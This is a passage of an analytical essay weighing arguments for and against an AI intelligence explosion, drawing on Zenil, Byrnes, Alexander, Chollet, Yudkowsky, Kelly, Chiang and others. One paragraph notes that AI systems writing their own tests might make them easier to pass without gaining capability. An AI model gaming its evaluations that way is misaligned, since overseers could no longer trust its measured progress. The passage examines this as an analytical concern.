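In practice, the successor is trained on a limited sample of text, so it drifts. Zenil and colleagues describe a simple case where each generation copies the frequencies it finds in N samples from the last. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, shrinks by a fraction 1/N on average each generation. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original diversity would be left after 100 generations. Real training is much more complicated, so this isn't a forecast for any real model,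 but there too random drift has no tendency to go in a useful direction.

Now suppose a share α of each round's data comes from outside, where α can vary between rounds. Each round multiplies the gap between the model and the outside data by 1 − α, so the fraction of the original gap left after many rounds is the product of these factors. The gap can still close if the outside share falls towards zero, provided it doesn't fall too fast. Zenil and colleagues therefore reject the claim that the share must stay above some fixed minimum. The table applies their formula to two cases.

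| Rounds completed | Gap left if the outside share falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Gap left if it falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

In the middle column, the total of the shares grows without limit and the gap closes. In the right-hand column, the total is limited and half the gap never closes. Even when the gap closes, the model has only caught up with the outside data, and going beyond that data requires something more.

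Zenil and colleagues call the extra ingredient symbolic model synthesis, in which a system builds explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models and tests what follows from them. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and proposes the rule "even numbers" can predict 10, which wasn't in the list. The rule may be wrong, so the system still needs an independent check. Symbolic models therefore help a system make better use of outside signals, but they don't remove the need for those signals.

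They also ran a small experiment with 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a string of zeros and ones. Three programs started with the same eight digits and had 14 rounds to work out each rule. The first added its own predictions to its evidence. It found one rule and predicted later digits with 54% accuracy, barely better than chance. The second received the true value of a random digit each round and found 42 rules. The third asked for the digit it was least certain of each round and found all 48. All three agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted at every stage, so internal consistency didn't reveal which ones were learning. The programs given correct answers were expected to beat the one that wasn't, but the third program's lead over the second suggests that a system can learn faster from the same amount of feedback if it chooses its experiments well.

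### Systems that run code and experiments

Zenil and colleagues say that their result doesn't cover systems with an independent test. A chess program can generate all its own games and still improve, because the rules decide who wins. A proof checker can reject a model's proof however confident the model is. An agent that rewrites a program and times it on a trusted benchmark also has an independent test, and today's AI research agents work this way. The theorem therefore rules out a loop of pure self-imitation, which is very different from the loop leading companies are trying to build.

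The paper says that Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra are still limited but "no longer purely statistical LLMs", because they incorporate neurosymbolic methods. Its definition is broad enough to include a neural network that reliably wrote, ran and revised its own models of the world. Part of the dispute with Marcus is therefore about labels. If companies keep adding tools to language models until they meet his requirements, he can say that language models alone were never enough, while the companies can say that their approach worked.

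Most of the paper's direct measurements concern plain language models. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 of them, with up to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits to see whether they approximate Solomonoff induction. This ideal prediction method combines the predictions of every program that could have produced the data, giving shorter programs more weight. If a predictor gave a simple statistical code a tenth of the weight in its mixture, it would assign every sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the code did. On its worst sequence of 24 digits, the best model assigned about 23 times less probability than the code, and the median model about a hundred billion times less. The models had no tools and could only predict the next digit, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that can write a program to find the pattern.

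A more serious problem for automated research is the tests themselves. The rules of chess never change, but in an intelligence explosion AI would become good at more and more things, and old tests would stop being informative. If AI systems also write the new tests, they may make the tests easier to pass without becoming more capable. Using another model as the judge helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the model it judges. In an exploratory analysis, Zenil and colleagues found that models from the same family departed from the simple rules tested in more similar ways (a correlation of 0.47) than models from different families (0.29).

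Chen and colleagues found a matching pattern in the research literature, where self-improvement is strongest when a formal checker determines what counts as better and weakest when a model assesses itself. Self-improvement should therefore be most effective at making AI software faster and cheaper, which a company can measure directly. It gets less feedback on research judgement, because it may take years to find out whether someone chose the right problem.

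A second formal argument is about self-knowledge. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose that a system can keep improving itself only if it can obtain and use a sufficiently complete description of its own workings. They take the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones. They find no evidence that current models have crossed their proposed threshold for self-knowledge.

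They present this as an assessment of today's designs, not as something their theorem proves. The loop also may not need this kind of self-knowledge. Engineers have built better and better models without a complete description of their own brains, and an automated researcher could build a successor the same way, by studying the training code and testing changes to it.

### A later and sharper explosion

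Byrnes puts human-level AI "probably" 5 to 25 years away, but he expects the change to be far more abrupt than most people who think it is near do. He guesses that once a brain-like system did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of a near-term explosion, in which the same step takes millions of person-years. In calendar time, he expects the step to take two years at most, and perhaps almost no time.

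Byrnes's main reason is that language models and brain-like systems learn differently. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing. This makes them useful early, but Byrnes thinks it also keeps them from going far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so it would look useless for a long time. By the time it could do serious intellectual work, it would already learn well enough to surpass people. Developers could then add more artificial neurons, run the system faster or make copies that share what they learn.

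He compares this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman after that takes very little. This is good evidence that a system that doesn't learn from people has no natural stopping point at the human level. But AlphaZero knew the exact rules of its games and could play millions of them quickly. A system learning to do science or run a company would get slower and less reliable feedback.

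Byrnes also expects the new system to need very little computing power. He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train and run an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person, and that training would take a couple of weeks. He bases this on his views about what the brain computes, which other researchers may not share. If he is right, a shortage of chips would hardly slow the explosion, and tens of thousands of groups could build such a system.

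He replies to people who expect gradual progress that they need to name a bottleneck that would let the new system do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. He can't think of one. In a note from July 2026, he answers a related objection, that language models have improved through a long series of small advances. He thinks many of those advances came from the models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing power, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. This is plausible, but nobody knows how such a system would be designed, and the first working version could have bottlenecks of its own.

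The scenario Byrnes describes may not be an intelligence explosion in the usual sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the speed of AI progress depends on the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. People who expect an explosion from current models think the difficulty will rise, but that AI labour will make the effort rise faster. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low after the breakthrough, so a small group of people could make most of the progress without help from AI. Years of progress would happen in months, but AI-driven research would shorten only the last part.

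### Whether a new paradigm would buy time

Alexander accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI needs a new paradigm, but rejects the common conclusion that the danger is therefore far away. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. By this rule, if *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least *f* more years for the next one is *a*/(*a* + *f*). Nine years have passed since the Transformer architecture appeared, and sixteen since modern deep learning began.

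| Breakthrough needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As large as deep learning | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* emphasises the 25% column, and a one-in-four chance of a new paradigm within three to five years is too high to ignore. But the 75% column, which follows from the same rule, leaves a one-in-four chance that the wait is longer than 27 or even 48 years. The rule also relies on a single past interval in each case and assumes that one breakthrough would be enough. It undermines confidence that a new paradigm is decades away without giving any reason to be confident that one is near.

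Alexander also expects a new idea to spread faster than the Transformer did. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, and he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. The chips needed for that are now in place. Companies are also looking for alternatives to the Transformer. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original Transformer paper, to study new architectures. The argument is weaker for systems that need a different kind of data. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds world models, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose versions are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. To get more training data, some companies are paying people to film themselves doing housework.

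Alexander and Byrnes disagree about what happens next. Alexander thinks a new paradigm would probably take over wherever language models stall, and progress would continue at about the same rate, so today's trends would still be a good guide. Byrnes thinks those trends would be almost worthless as a guide, because the new system would learn in a different way and need far less computing power. The history of the field supports Alexander's view. The brain is evidence for Byrnes's, since it learns from little data and runs on little power.

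Even if current models can never become superintelligent, they might also help researchers develop other approaches by writing code, running experiments and searching the literature. An explosion could then begin with language models and continue with another kind of system. This would bring the second position much closer to the first, because the missing abilities would be missing only until language models helped someone discover how to build them.

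Byrnes doubts that language models will find the new paradigm. He expects them to be useful as programming libraries and search engines are, without becoming researchers in their own right. He adds that it would make little difference to him if they did find it, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. But elsewhere in *Foom & Doom 1* he writes that progress towards brain-like AI depends on researchers who play with toy models and publish the results. Such small experiments are cheap and quick to run, so they are some of the easiest research to hand over to an AI agent. Current models could bring the new paradigm forward by years if many people already have promising ideas but lack the time to test them, though they may not help much if the difficult part is having the right idea.

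## The third position: limited from outside

People who hold the third position think it makes little difference whether a language model or a brain-like system takes over AI research, because either would depend on the outside world for data, experiments and problems. Some claim that this dependence makes an intelligence explosion impossible. Others make the weaker claim that the outside world determines how fast AI improves. The weaker claim is compatible with an explosion, since the world might allow very fast improvement.

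Chollet made the strong claim in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), two years before he published his definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in a reply for MIRI in December 2017. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote on his blog that he agreed with parts of the essay but not with its title.

### Specialised minds

Chollet argued that general intelligence doesn't exist and that all intelligence is specialised, an octopus's for being an octopus and a human's for being human. He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random chance on average across all possible problems. If every mind suits only certain problems, he reasoned, nobody can make a mind ever more intelligent by improving the brain alone, because the body and surroundings would have to develop too.

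The theorem is true, but it covers every possible problem, and in most of those the future has nothing to do with the past. Yudkowsky used coin flips to explain why this matters. Someone who considers every sequence of heads and tails equally likely will still give even odds after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, by contrast, learns from experience. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

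(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, for example, the rule gives tails one chance in six. It contains no knowledge of any particular coin, but it soon does well with almost any biased coin. People are more general still, because they also notice patterns.

| Predictor | Random flips, 73% heads | Random flips, 7% heads | One head, two tails, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess of 73% heads | As good as possible | Always far off | Always far off |
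| Laplace's rule | Close after a couple of hundred flips | Close after a couple of hundred flips | Settles on one-third heads and misses the pattern |
| A person | Learns the rough rate | Learns the rough rate | Soon predicts nearly every flip |

One predictor can therefore be more general than another in a world with regularities, even if neither is better across all conceivable worlds. Yudkowsky's example is that people can walk on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, and octopuses can't. This argument is a convincing answer to Chollet's use of the theorem.

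Chollet also doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, because the brain has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild, without human society, become "effectively animals" and cannot learn language later, though he acknowledged the evidence is scarce.

Yudkowsky thought people could learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learn to fly aircraft. He compared the children's case to sight. The part of the brain that handles vision needs light during childhood to develop properly, but only because light was reliably present as humans evolved. If a tenth of our ancestors had grown up in darkness, their brains would probably have evolved to manage without it. The fact that children need society therefore doesn't show how much of human intelligence comes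 from society.

Current models depend on human culture even more obviously than children do, since they learn most of what they know from human writing. But a company can copy a dataset of that writing in an afternoon, while every child has to absorb culture anew over twenty years, so the dependence is a much smaller obstacle for software.

Any mind needs some experience of a new situation before it can do well there, and this is the part of the argument from specialisation that survives. Yudkowsky accepted it but pointed out that the mind may not need much experience. An AI might take three days to learn to use an octopus's body, and a delay that short would hardly matter.

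### What the surroundings allow

Chollet argued that if the brain were what mattered most, the rare people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and would "take over the world", but in practice they don't. He added that someone with great potential born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and faced few intellectual challenges. In a 2019 interview, included in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he said that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time. Otherwise, Einstein might have remained a patent clerk, and Chollet suspects that many equally clever people never meet such a problem at the right time.

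Barak agrees with this part. He mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy whose adult life was sad. But he thinks that even a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were larger and faster than the real one. Comparing individuals is little help in judging that case, because Sidis was one person thinking at human speed.

Yudkowsky objected that differences between people are a poor guide to what other minds could do, since Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than anyone else's. He thought it was better to compare humans with chimpanzees, which live on the same planet with the same raw materials. The cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket doesn't show that the environment makes rockets impossible.

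The comparison is strong evidence that a better brain can do far more in the same world, but weaker evidence about speed. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years and had no writing for nearly all of that time. To build rockets, humans needed both a better brain and a very long accumulation of knowledge, roughly as Chollet's example of the prehistoric genius suggests. An AI system would skip most of the wait, because it could start with everything people have already written down.

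In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the blogger Flo Crivello uses Einstein to argue the opposite of Chollet's view. Many physicists of the time had university posts, better libraries and colleagues to talk to. If circumstances were the main limit on physics, one of them should have discovered special relativity first. The example fits both views, since the discovery needed an unusual mind and a problem that was ready to be solved.

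For AI research, then, the question is which of the two is scarcer. Crivello points out that AI companies offered pay packages of more than a million dollars because they couldn't find enough talented people. This is good evidence that intelligence was the bottleneck when he wrote, and it contradicts Chollet's statement that intelligence was never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. But the bottleneck can change, and Anthropic's backlog of unpursued ideas suggests that adding intelligence there may already help less than it once did.

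### Ability outside the brain

Chollet also argues that most human intelligence lies outside people's heads, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. When a scientist makes a discovery, much of the work happens in other people's results, in notes and in software. The scientist's own thinking may matter no more than a single transistor does to a chip. None of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. He wrote that civilisation will do this collectively, and that the resulting AI will be no more able than any of us to design a greater intelligence alone.

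This is a good argument against a lone genius machine that redesigns itself, but a much weaker one against the loop that AI companies are trying to build. As Crivello notes, nobody would make only one copy of such an AI. Developers can also add chips and power whenever they find something that works. Crivello thinks critics of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go, missed this advantage when they complained that it used about a megawatt of power while a human brain uses 20 watts. The same megawatt would run 50,000 human brains, but 50,000 people couldn't easily combine their efforts in one game.

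Yudkowsky made a similar point that people combine their abilities poorly. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with guidance from four strong players. Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries.

These cases are weaker evidence about research than they seem. Thousands of players who must agree on one move are a poor model of science, where people divide the work and build on each other's results. AlphaGo Zero, like AlphaZero, also had exact rules to practise with. Yudkowsky considered that objection and asked why a more general program couldn't learn to reason or do science in the same way. He noted that humanity also taught itself. But people did so by testing their ideas against the world, and much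 of that testing was slow.

Chollet is right that AI research is a collective process, but wrong to infer that AI systems couldn't carry it out. Millions of copies could share notes, software and results as a scientific community does. They could almost immediately adopt the parts of civilisation that exist as text and code. Laboratories, chip factories and skills nobody has written down would be much harder to reproduce.

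### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet's last argument, the most relevant to the pace of AI progress, is that science already improves itself but hasn't exploded. Discoveries lead to tools such as computers and the internet, which help scientists make more discoveries. Yet in AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, another part of the 2019 interview, he said that science uses exponentially growing resources to produce roughly linear progress.

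Chollet's evidence was work by the scientist Michael Nielsen, who had experts rate the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. If science were accelerating, the total significance per decade should rise sharply. Chollet says it stays flat in physics, biology and medicine. Counts of papers and patents rise, but he thinks they measure how many people work in science rather than how much they discover.

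He explained the pattern by comparing it to a device that measures its own acceleration and responds by accelerating harder. The device would still not reach infinite speed, because air resistance would grow until it stopped gaining speed. Without air, something else would limit it, ultimately the speed of light. Science meets similar resistance because the easy discoveries are gone, newcomers have more to learn, larger groups spend more time coordinating, and the remaining experiments need more expensive equipment.

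Barak disagrees with Chollet that scientific progress is linear. He thinks it has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress. Crivello and Yudkowsky point to the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially or faster for a long time. That refutes Chollet's general statement that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice, but not his narrower claim about science, because economic output and the significance of discoveries are different quantities. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress was linear, but he blamed human bureaucracy more than the difficulty of the problems.

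Even if Chollet is right about science, it doesn't follow that an explosion is impossible. Suppose science must double its resources every 15 years to keep progress steady, because each 15 years' worth of progress doubles the resources needed for further progress. Now suppose AI multiplies those resources by a hundred overnight and they stay at that level. Progress would at first be a hundred times faster, then slow as the problems got harder. The first year would yield about 37 years' worth of progress, the second 13 and the third 8. If resources had to double every five years instead, the first year would still yield about 19 years' worth.

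AI research that behaved like this would meet the pace definition of an intelligence explosion, but the burst would fade unless resources kept growing. Chollet's pattern of rising inputs and steady output doesn't show whether resources would keep growing, because human researchers have never been able to multiply their own numbers by making discoveries.

Another weakness of the calculation is that it multiplies every resource by a hundred, including equipment. AI would multiply research labour, but it couldn't immediately multiply chips or particle accelerators. If progress needs all of them together, the scarcest would soon hold back the rest. This supports Chollet's view, since he expects such a bottleneck whenever one part of a system improves faster than the others.

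Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks exist. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can't do new physics or biology experiments, and guessed that AI progress might speed up by only a factor of 50. These researchers would choose smaller experiments that needed less computing power and finished sooner. Outside limits would remove most of the thousandfold speedup, but a year's progress at the normal pace would still take only about a week. Yudkowsky has no data to support his guess, and Chollet has none from automated research to support his expectation of steady progress. Chollet said in 2019 that his view was an intuition and "not like a mathematical proof of anything".

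### Chollet's later views

Chollet has changed his mind about how soon human-level AI could arrive, but he still rejects the idea of intelligence growing without limit. In 2017 he said civilisation would develop superhuman AI "collectively over centuries". He thinks general AI could come by 2030, according to Summify's *ARC-AGI-3, Beyond Deep Learning & A New Approach To ML*, an automatic summary of his March 2026 interview on the podcast Lightcone (2026). Human-level and superhuman AI are different targets, but this is still a large change in outlook.

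He is also trying to build such a system. His company, Ndea, wants to replace today's neural networks with short symbolic programs that explain data as simply as possible. By Summify's account, he gives the approach only a 10 to 15% chance of success, thinks general AI might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code working on a large store of knowledge, and wants systems that keep improving without human engineers. That last aim is closer to recursive self-improvement than the title of his 2017 essay would suggest, but the essay accepted that self-improvement happens and denied only that it leads to an explosion.

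Chollet is sceptical about the output of current models for a similar reason. In a comment from May 2024 that Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, Chollet wrote that a lack of wordy, low-quality papers doesn't hold research back, and that using language models to produce a hundred times more of them would slow science down because researchers would have to find the useful ones.

In a post from about April 2026, Chollet also described a limit inside the mind. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes him as calling intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". This ratio is the learning efficiency in his 2019 definition of intelligence. He compares making a system more intelligent to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, further work barely changes it. Chollet thinks people are already close to the limit. He expects machines to have better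 memory and speed, but thinks people can mostly get these from external tools.

Towell replies with the same theorem Chollet relied on in 2017. If no method is best for every problem, then human minds can be close to the optimum only for the kinds of problem they evolved to solve. People can consider about seven things at once, and a notebook doesn't change that, because someone who has written down 500 variables still has to compare them a few at a time. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which depend on thousands of simultaneous interactions. Scientists with supercomputers had tried for decades to solve this prediction problem.

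AlphaFold is a good counterexample to the idea that human thinking plus tools leaves little room for improvement. But it also depended on the outside world, since it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent about fifty years working out.

Even if Chollet is right about the ball, the limit would do little to prevent an explosion. If no AI could learn much more from an experiment than the best human scientist can, a company could still run millions of systems at that level, day and night. No external tool can multiply a human scientist this way. The limit would rule out an AI with an "IQ of 10,000", but an explosion in the pace of research doesn't require one.

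### Experiments that thinking cannot replace

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argued that no mind, however powerful, could work out how cells age just by reading the existing research and thinking about it. Someone has to run experiments on living cells, and those take time.

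Simulations only partly solve this problem. They can run faster than the real process because they leave things out, so researchers have to check them against reality to see whether any of the omissions matter. Kelly therefore expects real-world processes to limit the pace of many innovations, however intelligent the machines working on them are.

Thinking can't replace experiments altogether, but it can reduce the number needed. A researcher who understands a problem well chooses a few informative tests, where someone who doesn't might run hundreds and learn very little. The time saved varies by field. In medicine, a trial that has to follow patients for five years will take five years even if a superintelligence designed it.

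AI research is less exposed to this problem, because its experiments are computer programs, which an automated researcher can often make smaller or faster. Kelly's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would quickly cure diseases than to doubt that AI software could improve explosively. But AI research isn't exempt, because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and researchers can only find out which by doing a large, expensive run.

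### Improvement by civilisations

In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang asks what recursive self-improvement would look like in people. He uses IQ for convenience, since proponents of an explosion assume that a single number can capture intelligence. If such self-improvement worked in people, someone with an IQ of 300 might find out how to raise another person's to 350, who could then find out how to go higher still. Chiang sees no reason to think that being very intelligent gives anyone this ability.

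He draws another example from programming. A compiler is a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and a good one makes the resulting program faster. Running such a compiler on its own code makes the compiler itself faster. Doing so again achieves nothing, because the faster compiler translates code in the same way as the slower one and so produces another copy of itself.

The example shows that a system can improve itself once and then stop, but compilers are a special case because they apply a fixed list of optimisations, whereas a research agent can look for new ones and test whether they work. The comparison better fits the closed loop that Zenil and colleagues analysed, in which a model learns only from its own writing.

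Chiang accepts that recursive improvement happens, but he thinks it happens to civilisations. When Isaac Newton invented calculus, he gave other people a tool for solving problems they couldn't have solved before, and some of them invented further tools, but he didn't become more intelligent himself. Collective progress of this kind needs many people who learn from one another, because even a genius working alone rarely makes one breakthrough after another.

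In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" refers to. Even if METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, the thing improving is still a company, with staff, investors, suppliers and an enormous number of chips.

Millions of AI researchers could form a community of the kind Chiang describes, so his argument doesn't show that an explosion must be slow. But it gives another reason not to judge such a community by its size. People bring different training, interests and mistakes to a problem, while copies of one model would share most of theirs. If they all overlooked the same idea, having a million of them wouldn't help find it.

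### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the debate pays too much attention to intelligence. They think power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, matters more for society. People today have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age, but better technology makes them vastly more powerful. AI is part of that technology, so more capable AI can make people more powerful rather than irrelevant.

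Capability also doesn't turn into power automatically. A system that designs bridges brilliantly can't build one unless somebody gives it money, materials and permission. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think people should focus on limiting the power of AI systems, and they expect AI to change the economy over decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Technologik similarly distinguishes faster-improving models from their wider effects, and suspects that many barriers to those effects wouldn't disappear just because the models got better.

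This plausibly explains why a hospital might take ten years to adopt a tool that a laboratory invented in a week, but it is less persuasive as an objection to an intelligence explosion. A company that wants to automate its own research has good reason to give its AI the chips, code and permissions the work requires, and it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or parliaments to change. AI could therefore improve very fast inside a few companies while daily life outside them changed much more slowly.

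Yudkowsky would probably also reject the assumption that people can separate capability from power. In his reply to Chollet, he asked why an AI that could design its own biological machinery would still depend on the human economy. Such an AI is possible in principle, but it would first have to build and test the machinery, so Kelly's point about experiments would still apply.

### How much the weak claim rules out

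None of these arguments establishes the strong claim, which would require showing that an outside limit stops every kind of AI before it achieves years of progress in months. Chollet shows that limits exist, but Yudkowsky calls inferring safety from limits the "bounded, therefore harmless" fallacy. A supernova's temperature is also limited, but it is still lethal.

The weak claim is much easier to defend, and people who make it often expect fast progress. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* names three conditions for a runaway loop: models must be able to keep improving themselves, each improvement must lead to a bigger one, and friction must not build up. It predicts enormous and disruptive changes within a few years, but says progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* calculates that the loop would have to be five to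 ten times stronger to sustain itself. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that a shortage of data could hold the loop back.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, compares AI research with older technologies. Smiths used iron tools to make more and better iron, and railways carried the materials for building more railways. In both cases people planned the work, and the capital they could raise limited its speed. The essay argues that AI is now improving AI in the same way, because METR measured Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks and people probably did much of the specifying. It says there is almost no evidence of AI planning and building its successor alone. But it also says this ordinary feedback could produce faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has seen before.

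The weak claim is compatible with very different rates of progress. If every new generation of AI required a three-month training run, there could be only four generations a year, however quickly the systems thought. If each generation brought as much progress as the whole of 2025, AI would make four years' worth of progress at the 2025 rate in one year, even with this external limit. With a tenth as much progress per generation, AI would advance more slowly than it did in 2025.

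## What each position takes the environment to do

The environment is everything outside an AI system that it depends on, including what it learns from, the experiments that show whether an idea works, and the supply of chips and energy. A three-month training run, a shortage of text and a cautious drug regulator are all environmental limits on AI, but they hold it back in different ways. On some views, the environment is also part of the intelligence itself, because minds rely heavily on tools, culture and other agents.

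Nobody in the debate denies that AI needs the first three. The positions differ on how much a more intelligent system could reduce that need.

| Position | What the system learns | Testing ideas | Chips and energy | Part of the intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible and near | People have already written most of it down, and AI can produce more by running experiments | Tests in AI research run on computers, and better judgement reduces their number | Today's stock allows a very large gain | No, the ability is mainly in the system |
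| Feasible, but not with current models | The world offers enough, but current models learn too little from it | A better learner would need far fewer tests | Enough, and far more than enough according to Byrnes | No, the ability is mainly in the learning method |
| Limited from outside | The world yields it slowly | Tests run at the world's pace | Scarce and slow to expand | Yes for Chollet and Chiang, but Kelly's argument doesn't need this |

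### The four roles

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses Archimedes to show how much a mind depends on what others have already found out. Archimedes may have been as brilliant as Einstein, but no amount of thinking would have made up for his lack of algebraic notation, a long record of planetary observations and the nineteenth-century measurements of light that preceded relativity.

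An AI system starts with nearly everything people have published, but it would still lack facts that nobody has gathered, such as how a training method behaves at a scale no one has tried. Ord adds that training data leave out a lot of context and much that people know but can't put into words, so a very intelligent system could lack certain skills because it had nothing to learn them from. LeCun makes a similar point when he compares a child with a language model, so his view is partly a claim about the environment.

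Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's reply to Chollet that big gaps in cognitive ability go with big gaps in the power to shape the environment. A much more capable researcher might therefore find a cheaper test or build an instrument that nobody else had thought of. Bostrom went further and suggested that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk answers with the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012.

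Both sides can use that example. The physicists were right 48 years before the test, so a machine that acted on their theory could have skipped the wait. But physicists also make many predictions that turn out to be wrong, and nobody could be sure before the experiment whether this one was right. Language models have the same difficulty on a small scale. Chen and colleagues report that without outside feedback, the models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make a good answer worse. Most new systems therefore check their work against something external, such as a program's output or a retrieved document.

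The disagreement about chips is mostly about timing. Ord estimates that developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on today's chips, would take decades. On that estimate, an explosion within a few years would have to happen on roughly today's kind of chip. This constraint matters least to Byrnes, who thinks one consumer graphics card could run a human-level mind.

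The disagreement in the last column is partly about definitions. If intelligence includes the body, other people and culture, as Chollet argues, then improving the brain improves only one part of it. But most of an AI agent's immediate surroundings are software, including its tools, its notes and the other agents it works with. An AI system could rewrite those too, so even someone who accepts Chollet's definition could expect much of the broader system to improve along with the model.

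### Three research tasks

The example below uses three tasks: speeding up a piece of code, finding a new training method and developing a drug. The durations are round numbers chosen for illustration. Finding the training method includes one full-size run of three months. The drug has to go through synthesis, toxicity tests and clinical trials. Luuk says synthesis takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, and clinical trials take years.

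| Task | Thinking | Testing | Share of the time spent outside the computer | Speed-up if thinking took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a piece of code | 8 hours | 10 minutes | None | 49 times |
| Finding a new training method | 2 months | 4 months | None | 1.5 times |
| Developing a drug | 1 year | 9 years | 90% | 1.1 times |

All three positions expect AI to do well at speeding up code. Even people who think current models will never run the whole loop accept that these models can improve a program when a computer can check every attempt. People who stress external limits would add that the gains stop once the code runs nearly as fast as the chips allow.

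Ord considers an agent that keeps redesigning its own harness, the software around the model, in a loop that takes seconds. He expects it to make some progress and then stall because the model stays the same, so this loop probably can't produce an explosion by itself. To keep going, the agent would also have to improve the slower parts of AI development, including training.

The positions differ most on the training method. The work of improving it happens entirely on computers, but thinking faster saves only a third of the time. People who expect an explosion soon think AI would also shorten the testing, for example by learning to predict large runs from small ones. People who doubt current models expect these models to test variations on known methods but miss really new ones. They think a better learner would get more out of every run. People who think the outside world sets the limit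 expect full-size runs to keep taking months and chips to stay scarce.

The three positions differ much less on the drug. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion very seriously, concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and companies have to comply with regulations. So an intelligence explosion could happen and a new drug could still take most of a decade to develop.

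### Choosing better tests

The table treats the amount of testing as fixed, but a good researcher also wastes fewer tests. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, built a simulation to find out how much this helps. Each simulated researcher has an intelligence β between 0 and 1, which is the probability of picking the best available idea instead of one at random. If a share r of the available ideas would work, the chance that the next test succeeds is

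β + (1 − β)r.

If half of all ideas would work, a superintelligent researcher with a β of 0.9 has a 95% chance of success on each try and an ordinary researcher with a β of 0.1 has a 55% chance, so the superintelligence finds its next success only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred would work, the chances are 90.1% and 10.9%, and the superintelligence is about eight times as fast. Its advantage never exceeds nine times (0.9 divided by 0.1), however rare good ideas become.

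That ceiling depends on the score given to the ordinary researcher. With a β of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the superintelligence could be up to 900 times as fast. Nobody has measured this score for human scientists, so the formula can't give the actual size of the advantage. It does show why intelligence helps most in fields where most ideas fail, such as drug discovery.

The simulation also assumes that intelligence never shortens a test. A perfect chooser finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and in 902 when each took a hundred. The finishing time grew by almost the same factor as the test length Luuk set, so the result illustrates his assumption but isn't evidence for it. The assumption suits clinical trials better than AI research, and Luuk accepts that purely digital fields are an exception because trial and error can run very fast there.

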